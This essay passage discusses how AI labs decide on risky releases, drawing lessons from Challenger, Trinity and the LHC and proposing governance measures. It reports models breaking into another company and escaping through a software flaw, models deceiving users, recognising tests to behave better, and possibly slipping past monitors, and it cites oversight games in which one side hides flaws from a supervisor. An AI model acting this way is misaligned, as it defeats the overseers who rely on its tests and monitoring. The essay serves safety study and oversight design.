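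Amodei makes a related case for Anthropic. Replying to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had criticised the company's weakened commitments, he listed safety decisions that had cost it money, including delaying the release of an earlier Mythos model. He argued that a leading company can raise industry standards by example, because job candidates and customers then expect the same of its rivals. He also defended the rewritten policy, saying Anthropic needed the flexibility.

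Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September that America could not pause because China would not. That is an argument against any slowdown, but it does not show that companies would choose well which releases to delay.

Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough, and has proposed laws on risk assessment, auditing and the speed of AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Critics doubt that the companies' requests for regulation are sincere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology firms of calling for rules in public while paying lobbyists to oppose them, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states.

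The Hugging Face incident gives both sides some evidence. OpenAI stopped part of its work without any known outside order, as defenders of company processes would expect. But it did so only after its models had broken into another company, which noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. A process that works after an incident may fail to hold a release when the only evidence of danger is an analysis that someone inside the company disputes.

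## Which lessons from the three cases apply to AI labs, and which do not?

The main evidence of danger on the evening before Challenger's last launch was an analysis that people inside one company disputed. Several writers have compared AI development with that evening or with the Trinity test, for different purposes, and some of them get the history wrong.

### The published comparisons

Price uses Challenger to show how an organisation can fail to listen to its own experts. He also names three differences from AI. The engineers who warned about the O-rings had designed the system they were worried about, so they were clearly the right people to ask, whereas AI researchers mostly warn about systems that nobody has built yet. NASA had institutions with the authority to assess the warning, even though they failed. And Challenger carried seven people, while the worst AI disasters could kill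 everyone. Price thinks the shuttle engineers' access to objective probabilities is only a difference of degree, since nobody had run large trials on the O-rings either. Since he wrote in 2023, AI labs have set up their own procedures, which narrows the second difference.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI labs with NASA, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant before its partial meltdown in 1979, and Boeing before two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. It finds four problems in each history: pressure to go ahead, confidence drawn from earlier successes, warnings that do not reach the people in charge, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to supervise. Barkett and colleagues see a parallel in labs that write,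 apply and enforce their own safety policies, and anyone can read the policies to confirm that labs do this. They also claim that people who urge caution at AI labs now bear the burden of proof, as Thiokol's engineers did, but this is harder to confirm because outsiders rarely see how a lab argues about a release.

*What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (2025) treats Challenger as an example of a public catastrophe that forces an industry to rethink its standards, and says AI had not yet had one. It also cites the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose makers had replaced hardware safeguards with software. Coding errors in the machine killed or seriously injured six patients in the 1980s. Willison (2025), a software developer, has a similar worry about *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. He wonders whether anyone will care until an attack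 causes serious economic harm. If labs wait for an accident, people are harmed before the labs learn from it, and this way of learning does not work for harms that nobody can undo.

The comparisons with Trinity are less certain. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits Los Alamos with putting top scientists on the ignition question. But he thinks they worked in "poor epistemic conditions", because secrecy ruled out external review and the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests that, even in secret, one group could have looked for the strongest arguments against proceeding, and another could have analysed the problem separately to see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons. Ord also cites the Castle Bravo miscalculation as a reason to doubt the ignition analysis, though that analysis had a far larger margin.

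In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and his students proposed that AI companies estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that a very powerful AI will escape human control. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to get away with something, such as hiding a flaw in a computer program, and the other tried to catch it. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger model led by 400 rating points, a lead with which a chess player would win about ten games in eleven. The estimate was 52 per cent in a debate game, where a judge could get 50 per cent by guessing, and 9 to 14 per cent in the others.

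Engels and colleagues describe the games as simplified and say that more realistic tests would be needed to estimate the constant. But *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a newspaper article, reports that Tegmark had found a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That is close to the failure rate in three of the games, but a model playing a villain in a short game is weak evidence about a real attempt to escape. Experts' estimates of the probability range from negligible to more than 50 per cent.

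The name is also unfortunate. Engels and colleagues call the story of Compton's estimate apocryphal, but in the next sentence they say the estimate led him to support the test. They give the figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the usual figure of three in a million, and the usual figure is itself doubtful.

The OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao made a different comparison when he signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. He wrote that the Manhattan Project thought it "might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and went ahead anyway, and that he feared competition with China would lead to similar risks (comment saved by a GitHub user in *Pacing the Frontier*; akrolsmir, 2026).

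Zhao misreads the history. The physicists who did the calculations, which concerned nitrogen rather than oxygen, had ruled out ignition of the atmosphere well before the test. Zhao's account better fits Compton, who kept worrying. The radioactive fallout from the same test better supports Zhao's larger point that rivalry makes people accept risks they would otherwise refuse, since Groves timed the test to suit the Potsdam conference.

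### Testing the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work object that AI has many more uses than a bomb and is much harder to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close likeness, and that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The same reasoning applies to comparisons between AI and the safety analyses for Trinity, the Large Hadron Collider and Challenger.

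The size of a nitrogen nucleus gave the Trinity ignition calculation a natural worst case. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how often an AI model will deceive people. The closest thing to an argument for such a limit comes from *AI control*, research that assumes a model is trying to get round its safeguards and examines whether it could succeed. Researchers have described what such an argument would look like, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated one for a powerful model that might be misaligned.

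Even a control argument depends on someone imagining what the model might try. Nobody had known about the software flaw that let OpenAI's models escape in July 2026. The Trinity fallout forecast had the same weakness, because the forecasters could assume the worst only about what they had thought of.

Timing is another difference. Trinity and Challenger each depended on one decision about one date, while an AI company releases several models a year. It can offer each model to a few customers first and withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. A lab therefore gives up less by being cautious than NASA would have. But a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The same escape showed that a model can do harm during a test, so a lab also needs to judge safety before it starts testing.

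Repeated decisions also let small risks add up. Engels and colleagues give the chance of still having control after a time *t* as

P(*t*) = (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*)

where *p* is the chance of losing control at each decision and *τ* is the time between decisions. If a lab takes a 1 per cent risk every three months, the chance that it is still in control falls to one half after about 17 years. If it takes a 10 per cent risk each time, that happens in about 20 months. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same. A lab might reduce it by learning from each release, or increase it by relaxing after each release that goes well. NASA relaxed, so the two dozen flights before Challenger's last launch may be a better guide for AI labs than the launch itself.

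A cold O-ring behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote in comments saved by akrolsmir, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters." Suppose one model in ten would deceive its users in ways that matter, and a test catches nine in ten of those. A model that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being deceptive. If four in five of the deceptive models recognise the test and behave well, the test catches only 18 per cent of them, and a model that passes has about an 8 per cent chance of being deceptive.

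The difference is smaller for tests that alter what they measure. NASA's leak check blew holes in the putty, and training a model to do well on a test may likewise change the model in ways that make the test less informative.

The last difference is that CERN could turn to physicists outside its staff for review, whereas an AI reviewer may share the AI author's mistakes. *Scalable oversight* methods use limited human attention to supervise systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no known documented case of a leading lab using such methods in production, and no known literature on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that AI systems now produce. So a lab has to choose which results deserve human attention, a problem that Los Alamos and CERN did not have on this scale.

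### Six suggestions and what they cost

These differences mostly affect how far a lab can trust an analysis. The cases are more useful for deciding how to handle an analysis the lab cannot fully trust.

A lab should write its analysis before it decides whether to release a model, and state what result would stop the release. The surviving account of the ignition argument postdates Trinity, so we do not know exactly what the people who approved the test had seen. Thiokol proposed its temperature limit so late that Mulloy could fairly object. Limits written early may be poor, however, because a new model can have abilities that nobody expected. Staff also have to revise the analysis whenever the model changes.

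A lab should record whether each check covered the assumptions or only the calculations. Hamming knew that he had checked only the arithmetic, but a manager who heard that "Hamming checked it" would not have known. The record should also explain words like "conservative". According to Ord, in 1939 Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction, while the physicist Leo Szilard thought it conservative to assume that one would happen. These notes take little time to write, but they create a list of what the lab has not tested, and its lawyers may object to that.

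An AI lab should decide who has the burden of proof before a dispute arises. Thiokol's managers treated inconclusive data as a reason to launch, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand how to interpret such data. A rule strict enough to stop bad releases will also delay some good ones, and a rule requiring certainty would stop them all. CERN could never have started the collider if it had needed to prove there was no risk. A lab could require less evidence for a small release than for a general one.

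Safety objections should reach the people making the decision early. Barkett and colleagues recommend that staff put objections in writing, that someone answer them in writing, and that the objections go to senior people without passing through the managers under pressure to ship. If Aldrich had heard Thiokol's objections, he would have had most reason to intervene early, while Thiokol still opposed the launch. Senior people would have to read some weak objections under this system. The lab must also protect those who object, since Thiokol reduced McDonald's and Boisjoly's contact with NASA after they testified.

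Someone who is not responsible for the schedule should be able to delay a release. NASA's safety office, which lacked that power, did not prevent the loss of Columbia. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to delay a release even when the managers responsible for shipping object. But a person who gains nothing from a release and would be blamed for a disaster has reason to delay too often. One remedy is to limit each delay to a few days and one stated question, and to require the board's agreement for anything longer.

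Large decisions should rest on at least two arguments that do not share an assumption. The case that the LHC would not produce dangerous black holes was stronger because it did not depend on Hawking radiation alone. Ord gives the example of German physicists in the wartime bomb programme, who mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons and, because nobody checked again, never found the mistake. So they relied on heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply. Developing a second argument takes skilled people away from other work, and sometimes there isn't one, in which case the lab may have to settle for a smaller release.

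### Two weeks before a release

Suppose a lab plans to release a model in two weeks, and its AI agents report that a new training method removes deception. The lab has trained a second version of the model with this method. The original version deceived the user in 8 per cent of test conversations, and the new version did so in none of 400.

The word "removes" is too strong. Even if the 400 conversations were a fair sample of real use, the result would be consistent with a true deception rate of up to about 0.75 per cent, or 7,500 conversations per million.

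A month ago, the lab concluded in its safety analysis that the original version is safe to release because it cannot do severe damage by itself and because a separate system monitors its conversations. The analysis does not rely on the agents' finding, so the lab can still release the original version on schedule. The finding matters if the lab wants to release the new version instead, or if a manager proposes switching off the monitoring to save money, because either choice would rely on a result that is a few days old.

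The lab then lists the checks on the finding.

| Check | Result | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| An AI reviewer compared the agents' paper with their code | They match | The working |
| Staff repeated the training three times | The same result each time | The chance that one run was lucky |
| The new version answered questions the agents had not seen | No deception in 400 conversations | Whether the method works on new questions of the same kind |
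| Someone compared the test with deception in real use | Nobody has done this | The main assumption |

Without the last column, the release team might report that the finding had passed three checks. Under the lab's burden-of-proof rule, a safety claim from AI agents cannot justify removing a safeguard until people have tested the claim's main assumption. So when the release manager says the evidence is inconclusive, the monitoring stays on.

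An engineer reads fifty of the conversations and notices that in several the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Her note goes to the chief executive and the officer who can hold the release, and the head of the project has two days to answer. He replies that the original version made such remarks just as often. If he is right, her observation does not explain the improvement. A colleague can check his claim in an afternoon.

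The officer holds the new version for five days so that staff can run one experiment. They train a copy of the original model to deceive users in a particular way that they do not disclose to the agents. They then apply the method and check for the planted deception in conversations that resemble ordinary use. If the deception remains, the method may only have taught the model to pass the agents' test. If it is gone, the finding is stronger, although planted deception may be easier to remove than deception that arises by itself.

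Finally, the officer asks whether the monitoring is a separate argument, and finds that the lab trained the monitor on the same examples of deception that the agents used to develop their method, so a model that deceived people in an unfamiliar way might get past both. The lab therefore adds a safeguard that does not depend on recognising deception, such as requiring a person to approve any payment or any change to another company's computers.

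If the experiment goes well, the lab can release the new version on time or a few days late, with the monitoring on and a more modest claim in its report. If it goes badly, the lab can release the original version and keep working on the method.

### The case against

Delay can also make people less safe. If the training method works, customers keep using a more deceptive version for as long as the lab holds back the new one. Safety staff are scarce too. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote in the comments on "Pacing the Frontier" that safety teams already have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Time they spend on this release leaves them less for the next problem.

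*Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* argues that pauses are unlikely to make a long-term difference and may create an "overhang", in which several companies or countries reach similar capabilities at about the same time. It suggests that without the Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb would have come several years later and probably in several countries at once. This is a serious objection to a pause of years, but it hardly applies to a five-day hold. However, a lab with six releases a year would lose a month if it held every one.

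A lab that waits also does not stop its rivals from going ahead. Ord points out that if Teller's fear had been correct, a secret German test could have destroyed the world as easily as an American one. But fear of a rival can be mistaken. Germany had given up its bomb programme in 1942, and Ord thinks some Allied scientists might have stopped work if they had known. He adds that better information can also speed up a race if it shows that the rival is close.

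The evidence from the cases is also thin. Barkett and colleagues chose theirs because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how organisations drift towards failure but not how often they fail. Trinity, Challenger and the LHC are well known for similar reasons. Nobody has counted how often managers overruled a worried engineer and nothing went wrong, so we cannot tell how many good decisions these suggestions would have delayed. Ord warns against fitting expectations too closely to a single case, and compares the history of the bomb to another traveller's account of a journey "in a nearby land".

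How much evidence a suggestion needs depends on how much time or money it would take. Writing down what a check covered takes perhaps an hour, so one good example is reason enough to try it. A power to delay releases could cost a company weeks of sales each time, and we can't tell from three cases whether it would prevent enough harm to justify the loss.
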